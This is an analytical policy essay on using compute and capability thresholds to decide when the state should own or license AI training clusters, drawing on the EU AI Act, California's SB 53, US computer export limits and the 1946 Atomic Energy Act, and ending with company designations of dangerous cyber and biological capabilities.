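How quickly each error grows depends partly on the unit the law uses. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a training run takes the same number of operations on any hardware, whereas developers can train much larger models on the same number of chips as the chips improve. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined peak of 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The same number of H100s has a peak of 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A law that allowed private operators 25,000 chips would have let them roughly triple their capacity by upgrading.

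A cutoff in dollars loosens over time because the same money buys more computing every year, while a cutoff in FLOP/s does not loosen in this way. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling time of 2.1 years for the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips, or growth of about 1.39× a year. The table shows how long a private operator at the cutoff would take to match a cluster that started with ten times its capacity, if the operator replaced its chips whenever better ones became available.

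| Unit of the cutoff | Yearly growth in allowed capacity | Catch-up time at 10× a year | Catch-up time at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | None | 12 months | 25 months |
| Dollars | 1.39× | 10.5 months | 19 months |
| Number of chips | 1.65× | 10 months | 17 months |

The unit matters most when algorithms improve slowly, since better hardware then makes up more of the total gain. A cutoff in megawatts, like the 20-megawatt test in the data-centre moratorium bill, also allows more computing capacity as chips become more energy-efficient. One advantage is that the electricity company already knows how much power a site can draw.

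A cutoff in FLOP/s limits the first error but worsens the second, because smaller companies can afford sites above the cutoff as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. If prices kept falling at the rate they cite, the same run would cost about $26 million three years later. A dollar cutoff would still spare companies with modest budgets, but they could train with more computing every year.

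Cheaper chips do not make a 10^26 run any less dangerous, so a government that raised the threshold to lighten the burden on those companies would be accepting more risk, as Heim and Koessler stress.

Even a figure in FLOP/s is ambiguous unless the law specifies the numerical precision, as DeepSeek's cluster showed. A cutoff of 10^20 FLOP/s could mean 101,000 H100s if the law counts 16-bit operations, 51,000 if it counts 8-bit ones, or 25,000 if it also counts sparsity. Hooker complains that existing laws do not address reduced precision.

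Fixing the format at 16 bits would settle the count for current chips but understate the capacity of future chips designed mainly for less precise arithmetic. Using the highest speed in any format would overstate capacity. If a manufacturer added a very fast low-precision mode, a site with the new chips might exceed the cutoff even if its operator could not train any faster. Heim and Koessler recommend that laws refer to "operations" rather than floating-point operations, in case developers stop using floating-point numbers. That would keep the law applicable but would not resolve how to compare operations of different precision.

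### Reasons to keep a simple number

Heim and Koessler still consider training compute the best available measure for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. Developers can estimate it from their plans before training starts, and outsiders can verify it without seeing the code or data. A developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer could deliberately make a model score badly on a known capability test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so they have most of the records a regulator would need.

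These advantages are even greater for a cutoff on capacity, since the owner knows a site's peak before ordering the chips and inspectors only need to count them. A fixed cutoff also lets investors know before construction whether the state could take a building worth billions of dollars, whereas an adjustable cutoff could turn a legal private site into state property without any change to the site.

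*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that regulators cannot test for a kind of failure that nobody has anticipated. Under a capacity cutoff, the state controls the largest sites even if nobody has thought of the right test. This is a good reason to use a cutoff alongside tests, but the cutoff does not cover smaller sites, where unexpected failures can also occur.

A fixed cutoff could also still help the state find the first site to reach a new capability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in them first. If that pattern continued, the first site would be above the cutoff as long as the largest training runs needed a cluster larger than the cutoff. The state would still have to identify it among a growing number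 of large sites, but it would have access to all of them.

### When the largest run is not the best model

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest recent exception to the pattern. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers had usually spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, which holds post-training at $2 million, a model with $20 million of pre-training could match an earlier one with $200 million.

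OpenAI could in principle have used these techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because it faced pressure from competitors and because post-training a larger model would have needed more time, data and experiments than it had. If a fixed cutoff had fallen between the capacities the two training runs needed, the state would have taken the site that trained GPT-4.5 but not the site that trained the smaller, better model.

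Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models took less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold every year. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which a cluster at a fifth of the 2023 cutoff can deliver in 90 days. If a state had owned only the sites above that cutoff, most of these models could have been trained at sites it didn't own.

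Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was starting to need so much compute that developers would soon have to increase their total training compute to keep improving their models. Including experiments, OpenAI also probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The best models may therefore still come from companies with very large amounts of computing, even if no single site needs to be large.

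Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. On one public ranking, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Small models often beat much larger ones. For instance, Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She writes that fixed limits work well for stable quantities such as birth weight or blood alcohol, but not for something that changes every year.

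Hooker's comparisons of model sizes exaggerate the point. Parameters are only one component of training compute, and a developer can train a small model on far more text. Many of the efficient models were also newer, so they show that the compute needed for a given performance falls over time, not that extra compute has stopped helping developers who use the same methods. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the purpose of compute thresholds, which is to select models for further tests. That answers her criticism of reporting rules, but not of a law under which the state takes a site without testing anything.

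Ball warned in 2024 that training a model across several sites could make thresholds for individual facilities ineffective, though he doubted that the most extreme version, training large models on millions of home computers, would ever work. The sites must exchange updates constantly, and the delay grows with distance. OpenAI has already trained one model on several clusters. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the company's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power for that run.

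Measuring each building separately may therefore not be enough for a state-ownership law. The law could count all the sites an operator uses for the same training run, but inspectors would then need to know how the operator uses its sites and networks. This would remove one of the main advantages of a capacity cutoff, which is that inspectors can apply it by counting chips.

### Errors under state ownership

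Reporting a harmless site takes a company some time on paperwork, but if the state has to own that site, the public pays for it. Renting a cluster at the 2023 cutoff would cost about $1.6 billion a year at $1.80 an hour for each H100, a price that Heim and Koessler assume and call optimistic. If the state began with five such clusters and their number grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, it would have 57 after three years. The yearly cost would rise from $8 billion to about $34 billion, even if computing prices kept falling.

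The state would also find it hard to undo a mistake. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, if companies can drop them once tests show a model is not dangerous. A government cannot return a site as easily once it has compensated the owner, moved the staff and ended customers' contracts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and opposes using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. By taking over a site, the state gains the power to make that decision for every later training run there.

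The first error leaves the state with expensive sites that no longer give it exclusive control of the capability it was worried about. If the law dealt only with ownership, owners of smaller sites would have no duties under it, and the government might not learn that one of them had caught up. Operators would also have a much stronger incentive to stay below the cutoff than under a reporting rule. Many would probably build sites just under it, where a small gain in efficiency would let them train the models that the law was meant to keep out of private hands.

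Heim and Koessler generally advise setting a higher threshold when the requirements are stricter. A state that followed this advice would take fewer sites, but at a catch-up rate of 10× a year, each tenfold increase in the cutoff would let private operators reach a given capability a year earlier. They are more willing to let a compute threshold alone decide the outcome when it affects only a handful of rich companies, as in their proposal that the largest cloud providers check their customers' identities. A fixed cutoff can meet that condition when lawmakers set it, but not once many companies can afford a site of that size.

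## Cutoffs that are adjusted over time

Lawmakers can write an indexed cutoff, which changes by a stated rule or at scheduled reviews. Indexed cutoffs have three main designs. A falling cutoff drops as training becomes more efficient, so the largest legal private cluster stays too small to produce the capability that worried the state. A rising cutoff grows with the largest clusters, so the state owns or licenses roughly the same number of sites each year. In the third design, an agency reviews the cutoff on set dates and may raise or lower it.

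### Why one cutoff falls and the other rises

The two errors of a fixed cutoff require opposite corrections. The cutoff has to fall at the catch-up rate to contain a capability, but it has to rise about as fast as the largest clusters grow to keep the state's caseload steady.

The table starts from the 2023 cutoff of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100 chips. It uses a catch-up rate of 10× a year and Heim and Koessler's figure of about 4× a year for the growth of training runs, on the assumption that the largest clusters grow as fast as training runs.

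| Design | Cutoff after three years, in H100 chips | What stays roughly constant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 101,000 | The number in the law |
| Falling | 101 | The capability that private operators cannot reach |
| Rising | 6.5 million | The number of sites the state must own or license |

After three years, the rising cutoff is 64,000 times as high as the falling one. No compromise between them would achieve both aims, so lawmakers have to decide which aim matters more.

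If a rising cutoff is always a tenth of the state's largest cluster, K in the catch-up formula stays at 10. At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the state then keeps a lead of about one year for as long as its clusters keep growing, and no capability stays out of private hands for longer than that. An operator just below the cutoff gets four times as much computing each year and methods ten times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 40-fold a year. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold, which covers about 15 new models a year, has the same weakness.

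State ownership creates a further problem if the cutoff rises in proportion to the size of the largest cluster. If the state owns that cluster, its own building programme sets the cutoff for everyone else. The maximum size of private clusters would double if the state built a cluster twice as large, and would stay the same if the state stopped building. Each increase would also leave the state owning older sites that the law no longer required it to own.

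Heim and Koessler give other reasons to raise a threshold. Regulators may learn that the models it covers are harmless, or society may get better at coping with them, for example because more organisations have defences against a dangerous capability. Efficiency gains therefore set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even a threshold that moves automatically.

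### The arithmetic of a falling cutoff

A falling threshold on training compute follows from the catch-up formula:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

T0 is the threshold when the law takes effect, g is the catch-up rate that the law assumes, and t is the time in years. With T0 at 10^26 FLOP, the rates discussed earlier give these thresholds:

| Assumed rate g, per year | After one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
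|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 20× | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 57× | 1.8 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 5.4 × 10^20 |

The first rate lowers the threshold to about the compute DeepSeek used for V3. The last lowers it to about a quarter of Belfield's figure for GPT-2. It seems very unlikely that three years of progress could let a run smaller than GPT-2's match one of 10^26 FLOP, which is a good reason not to write Scher's weighted mean into law.

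Even a moderate error in g becomes large, because it compounds. If the true rate differs from the assumed one, the threshold is wrong by a factor of

(true rate / assumed rate)^t

If lawmakers assume that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year and the true rate is 3×, the cutoff will be 37 times too low after three years. The state will be taking over sites with 101 chips when a cutoff of 3,700 would have been enough. If they assume 3× and the true rate is 10×, the cutoff will be 37 times too high after three years. A private operator with 3,700 chips could then train in two and a half days a model that the law was meant to stop it from training even in 90 days. Both rates are within the working range, so careful lawmakers could make either mistake.

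As a cutoff falls, it also covers sites that are hard to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, gives judgements of how hard it would be to find clusters of different sizes. The table shows these judgements alongside how long a cutoff of 101,000 H100s would take to fall to each size.

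| Cutoff, in H100 chips | Difficulty of finding such a site | Years at 3× | Years at 10× | Years at 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 16 | Challenging | 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

At the central rate of 10×, the state could be looking for clusters that it might not be able to detect after two years. After three, it would have to own clusters as small as 101 H100s, which cost about $3 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use. Many ordinary data centres are larger than that. Newer chips are also faster, so a cluster could reach the cutoff with fewer of them. If performance per chip keeps growing 1.65× a year, about 22 of the chips on sale three years later would match 101 H100s.

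By then the state would also have to find chips that owners had bought legally while the cutoff was higher. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) warns that smuggled chips may leave no sales or financial records. He considers widely scattered hardware difficult to bring back under control and algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. A government that expected its cutoff to fall would therefore have to register much smaller chip sales from the first day, long before it meant to own or license the clusters built from those chips.

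The falling cutoff would eventually reach a single chip. If it started at 101,000 H100s and fell tenfold each year, this would take five years, although a rate that high may not last that long. Barnett expects control based on computing to become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Proposals for a ceiling that moves down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known call for a falling limit in 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all large computing clusters used for AI, set a cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train a model, and "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms improved. He did not give a formula for lowering the cap. His cap was meant to stop frontier training everywhere, whereas a state-ownership law would let it continue under government control.

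Scher and colleagues turned the idea into treaty language. Their draft sets four limits:

| What the limit covers | Limit | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Smaller training runs | 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| Chip clusters | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

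The cluster limit is about a six-thousandth of the 2023 cutoff. It covers chips in the same place, chips on different machines with network links totalling more than 25 gigabits per second, and chips that work together over any network. The treaty also settles the dispute over number formats that arose with DeepSeek's cluster. Inspectors would count a training run's operations in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever was higher.

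Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. An operator with an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, could train a small model with 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. The limit on new runs is below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave room for better algorithms. Algorithmic progress would use up that margin in a year at a catch-up rate of 3× and in less than six months at 10×.

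Scher and his coauthors acknowledge that a cluster limit has to fall too. At the 3× a year they assume, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below one chip in about two and a half years. Scher has since estimated a much higher catch-up rate, with a median of 16× a year. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to one chip after a year.

The treaty therefore tries to reduce g. It would ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. If the ban worked, the limits would have to fall only fast enough to offset progress by researchers who evaded it. A government that took over the largest clusters but left software firms and universities alone could not reduce g this way.

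A technical body would test models from approved runs to see what each amount of compute could produce. Its director could change the limits at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Review conferences would meet every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring both countries' consent protects the limits from pressure to relax them. However, either country could also stop a necessary reduction from becoming permanent.

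Under the treaty, chips and large data centres could remain privately owned. The data centres could stay where they were, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The authors suggest that the US government could carry out this consolidation through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

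### Effective compute as a trigger

A regulator could adjust for the efficiency of each developer's methods instead of predicting one rate of improvement for the whole industry. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, a company whose methods were four times as efficient as those of the reference date would cross it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of actual training compute.

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their own models. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised new safety evaluations at every fourfold increase. It also promised tests every three months, to catch improvements that needed little extra training, and lengthened this interval to six months in October 2024. OpenAI promised tests at every twofold increase in effective compute in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In April 2025, it replaced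 that rule with tests for each frontier model it plans to release and for agents that substantially extend what its systems can do.

Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits companies better than governments. A company knows its own methods and can compare a new model with its earlier ones. A regulator would first have to choose between loss and test scores as the measure of performance. It might also need access to trade secrets valuable to competitors to check a claimed efficiency gain. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation until researchers have agreed on a standard measure.

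The difficulty is greater for a cluster-size cutoff, because training methods depend on the operator rather than the site. Two identical clusters would fall on different sides of the cutoff if one operator had better software. A company could cross the cutoff by hiring a good researcher. Inspectors would have to study code and test results to determine whether the state should own the site.

### Review clauses in Europe and California

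The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings additional duties for its developer. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". The Commission does this through delegated acts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that these do not need full parliamentary approval.

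The article does not specify whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold, so the Commission could cite the same clause for either. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover a given capability. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should move with the frontier, which would usually mean raising it. They also find the reference to hardware efficiency confusing, because cheaper computing does not change the risk from a given training run.

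An agency with the power to update a threshold may not use it quickly. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025, published almost a year after the Act entered into force, still used 10^25 FLOP. If the catch-up rate was 10× a year, the minimum compute needed for a given capability fell about tenfold in that time.

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would still require a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed the state's debate, called for practical compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure. It noted that most risks vary continuously,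 while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. A yearly review lets the legislature reconsider that boundary without deciding in advance how it should change.

### Limits on computer exports

The United States has already spent years adjusting a limit on computing capacity. To keep powerful computers from potential adversaries, it required a licence to export machines above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The 2023 cluster cutoff also used a theoretical figure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cautioned that MTOPS did not measure a machine's actual performance on any particular task.

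The limit rose with the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold in eight years, or about 2.4× a year. Most of the revisions came in the last two of those years. This was in effect a rising cutoff, except that officials chose when to raise it and by how much.

Auditors repeatedly found the reasons for the changes weak. A Stanford University study of the foreign supply of fast computers was a key part of the case for relaxing the rules in 1996, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found two significant limitations in it. Under the relaxed rules, the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, and GAO found that only 141 of them (3.4%) had required a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) reviewed the January 2001 increase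 and concluded that the President had again failed to justify the change adequately.

The increase of January 2002, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, shows how industry could influence the limit. It began with a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would win it if the limit stayed the same. The President's report to Congress named ten companies as makers of such servers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was producing them. The Department of Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

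A 1998 law required the President, before raising the limit, to report on whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the 2002 justification focused on supply and did not adequately cover military uses or their effect on national security. The State Department replied that the controls no longer worked because a buyer could link many smaller computers together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that such a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance machine. The government raised the limit without resolving this disagreement.

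Officials were slower to replace MTOPS, which they knew was a poor measure. By 2002, government and industry officials had told GAO that it was out of date. The Department of Commerce convened a panel of experts in 2004, and in February 2006 the President replaced MTOPS with a formula called Adjusted Peak Performance, which weights processors by type. He set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillion weighted operations per second).

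GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the agency could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other values they had considered, because the officials had not documented their steps. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that the Department of Commerce had licensed for export under extensive conditions since the 2002 increase would no longer need a licence. Changing the unit can hide a substantial loosening like this one, because few people can compare the old number with the new one.

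The Defense Department defended the change partly by arguing that computers quickly become obsolete. GAO answered that a computer the US government no longer found useful might still have military value to another country. The same disagreement applies to whether cutoffs should rise or fall over time, because an old cluster may be weak compared with the newest one and still be able to train a dangerous model.

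Foreign supply can make an export limit pointless, because the buyer goes elsewhere, so some of the increases may have been sensible even though officials justified them badly. That reasoning does not apply to a domestic ownership rule, because a dangerous model trained at a domestic site does not become safer if foreign companies could train it too. The lobbying problem would probably be worse under an ownership law, since the owner of a large cluster could lose the whole site, while an exporter stood to lose some sales. Companies with state licences might instead lobby for a lower cutoff that imposed the same costs on smaller rivals.

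### Simple rules and scheduled reviews

Critics of efficiency-adjusted thresholds mainly object that complex rules are harder to enforce. They argue that a threshold that only decides who must report to a regulator needs to cover the most powerful models of the day, and that a simple number does this well enough. The objection is strong against effective compute, because using it means arguing over methods at every site. It is weaker against a cutoff that rises or falls on a published schedule. The law could list the capacity that applies on each date, and inspectors would still only have to count chips. The difficulty is choosing the numbers years in advance.

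A scheduled review avoids most of that difficulty because the agency starts each time from new evidence. Suppose officials expect a catch-up rate of 10× a year and the true rate is 20×. A formula set at the start would leave the cutoff eight times too high after three years. If the agency instead measured the requirement accurately every year, reset the cutoff immediately, and lowered it at the expected 10× rate between reviews, the cutoff would be at most twice too high. The agency would need only a rough estimate of g to choose its safety margin.

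That margin has to cover both the time between reviews and the time the agency takes to act. If the cutoff stays still in the meantime, the requirement falls by

g^(years between reviews + years of delay)

| Review schedule | Fall at 3× a year | Fall at 10× a year | Fall at 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months, with three months' delay | 2.3× | 5.6× | 9.5× |
| Every year, with six months' delay | 5.2× | 32× | 89× |
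| Every three years, with no delay | 27× | 1,000× | 8,000× |

Reviewing the cutoff every three years would be far too slow to contain a particular capability, unless the agency could also act between reviews. Even a yearly review would need a margin of about 30-fold at the central rate. Heim and Koessler recommend checking whether a compute threshold needs updating at least every couple of months. An agency could adjust a numerical threshold that often, but it could hardly transfer ownership of data centres as frequently.

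The agency would also need to know how little compute a capability now requires. Private operators below the cutoff have the best evidence, but a law that covers only large sites would not require them to share it. Scher and colleagues' treaty solves this by requiring developers of medium-sized runs to submit their models for tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* likewise recommends using capability tests to recalibrate a compute threshold, though not as the direct trigger for a pause. The tests would have to include improvements made after training because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, letting a model reason for longer or look up documents can greatly change its risks without more training compute.

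Sudden advances would still be a problem, because no smooth schedule can anticipate them and the next review might be months away. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. An agency with emergency powers like those in the treaty could lower a licensing cutoff for 30 days and stop training runs at newly covered sites while it examined the evidence. Nationalising those sites for 30 days would not be sensible, because owners would expect notice and compensation, and the computing needed for the capability would keep falling until the state took possession.

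## Triggers based on what a facility or model can do

Lawmakers who set a cutoff in chips or FLOP/s have to estimate what that capacity will be able to produce years later, and they can easily be wrong by a factor of 30. They could instead use a capability-based trigger, which depends on what a model can do or what a facility could produce, whatever the facility's size.

Such a law could test either models or facilities. In a model test, officials decide whether a finished model has shown a listed capability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help. In a facility test, they decide whether a site could produce such a model within a set time, even if its operator has never tried.

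A model test and a facility test can give different results for the same site. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cannot chain software exploits together the way its Mythos 5 can, partly because Anthropic chose not to train it on such tasks. Officials who tested only Opus 5 might see no reason to act. Under a facility test, they would consider what the same chips could have produced if Anthropic had trained the model on those tasks.

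### The ownership test of 1946

Section 4 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of facilities for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and outlawed other ownership unless a facility met two conditions. The facility had to be useful for research and development in listed fields, which included nuclear processes and medical uses of radioactive material. The Commission also had to consider the facility's potential production rate too low for its operator to make enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

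Congress gave no figure for the rate, the quantity or the period. The second condition amounts to a comparison, and a facility failed it if

potential production rate × reasonable period ≥ material needed for one weapon

Suppose a weapon took ten kilograms and the Commission considered two years a reasonable period. A laboratory able to make three kilograms a year could make six in that time and would stay exempt. If its engineers then found a process that doubled the yield, it could make twelve kilograms in two years and would lose the exemption, even with no new machines. A new weapon design that needed only five kilograms would have the same effect. Congress would not have to amend the Act in either case.

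The word "potential" required the Commission to consider what a laboratory's equipment could produce, so a laboratory could not keep its exemption by running powerful equipment one day a week. The Commission could also extend the definition of fissionable material to any other substance that it found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction, so a newly discovered bomb material could be covered without a new law.

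This flexibility depended on the judgement of the Commission's five members, whom the President nominated and the Senate had to confirm. They could hold no other job, and the President could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A committee of nine civilians, which met at least four times a year, advised them on scientific and technical matters, including production. But the Commission had an interest in how it judged a facility, because it would own any that it found too productive.

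Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2023). The current provision, *Production of Special Nuclear Material* in the U.S. Code, keeps the 1946 test almost word for word but adds an exception for facilities the Commission has licensed. A facility test can therefore work in a system that combines state ownership with licensed private sites.

### What an AI version would have to specify

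An AI law could cover any facility that, in an agency's opinion, could train a model with a listed capability within a set time. The comparison would be

peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time limit ≥ training compute the capability needs

The right-hand side falls as algorithms and data improve, so the test would cover smaller sites without a new number in the law. The agency would in effect be lowering a cutoff based on the progress researchers had made instead of a rate lawmakers had assumed.

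The research condition of 1946 would not work well in an AI law. Under it, the state owned any plant with no research use, however slowly the plant produced. An AI law that copied this condition would give the state every ordinary company server that could train any model. An AI law would need only the condition on potential production, and lawmakers would have to settle several matters that were simpler for uranium.

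Lawmakers would first have to define the capability that triggers state ownership or licensing. An atomic weapon needed little definition in 1946, but skill at breaking into computers is a matter of degree. A model might be able to hack one browser but not another, or succeed only with an expert's help. The law would need to state how many systems a model must be able to break into, how well defended those systems must be, and how much human help the model may have.

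The time limit affects the result as much as the definition does. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP with the best current methods, and a site runs H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The table gives the smallest site the test would cover.

| Time limit | Smallest site covered, in H100 chips | After a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,500 | 3,250 |
| 180 days | 16,300 | 1,630 |
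| One year | 8,000 | 800 |

The agency must also decide which algorithms to assume. An operator with a year to spare can wait for better methods before it starts. If it waits for a time w, then by the end of the period it can deliver effective compute in proportion to

(time limit − w) × g^w

where g is the catch-up rate. At 10× a year, the best plan under a one-year limit is to wait almost seven months and then train for about five. The operator gets 1.6 times as much effective compute as it would by starting immediately, so a site with 5,000 H100s would be enough instead of 8,000. With a two-year limit, waiting raises effective compute eightfold, and most of the agency's estimate would rest on a forecast of future algorithms. A limit of five months or less avoids the forecast, since an operator then gains nothing by waiting. The price is that the test would miss smaller sites whose operators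 were willing to take a year.

Starting materials are a harder problem. The Commission could judge each plant largely on its own because Congress had made all fissionable material government property and required licences for transfers of uranium and thorium. The Commission also had to make sure that no one to whom it distributed fissionable material got enough for a weapon. An AI operator, by contrast, can download an open-weight model and train it further. If the model was already close to the capability and the further training took 1% of the original compute, as fine-tuning usually does, 325 H100s could finish the work in 90 days. An agency would exempt many sites it ought to cover if it assumed that every operator started from nothing, but it might have to cover thousands of small sites if it counted every downloadable model as a possible starting point.

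The 1946 wording helps with training spread over several sites. It refers to what "the operator of such facilities" could produce, which arguably lets the Commission consider one operator's plants together. An AI law should explicitly allow this.

Finally, lawmakers would have to choose an agency to decide which sites are covered. Technical staff and protection from dismissal would matter as much as they did in 1946. The agency should not also run the state's clusters, because it would then be deciding whether its own competitors could keep theirs. Every few months, it could publish its estimate of the smallest covered site, so that owners could compare their planned chip counts with it before building.

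### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

AI companies already test their own models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's policy on such capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called Critical for computer security. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach that level. One is to find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

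OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level for its forthcoming model Astra. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold and described the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra succeeded far more often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

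Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. The model built an attack that began when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The decision still required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems and these expert tests covered two. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that Astra could work "across many well-protected systems", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That is a reasonable inference from the results, but an owner about to lose a data centre would dispute it in court.

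OpenAI itself wrote the definition, organised the tests, made the decision and chose the consequence. Two days after the designation, it released the model with stronger safeguards, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), and limited access to the most advanced security functions.

### Anthropic's decisions on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

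Anthropic applied the CB-1 safeguards to Opus 5.5 as a precaution, not because a score had crossed a line. Anthropic (2026) explains that the model is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as being at this level. For one of those models, Mythos 5.1, the company admitted that nobody could say with full confidence whether any model had passed the threshold.

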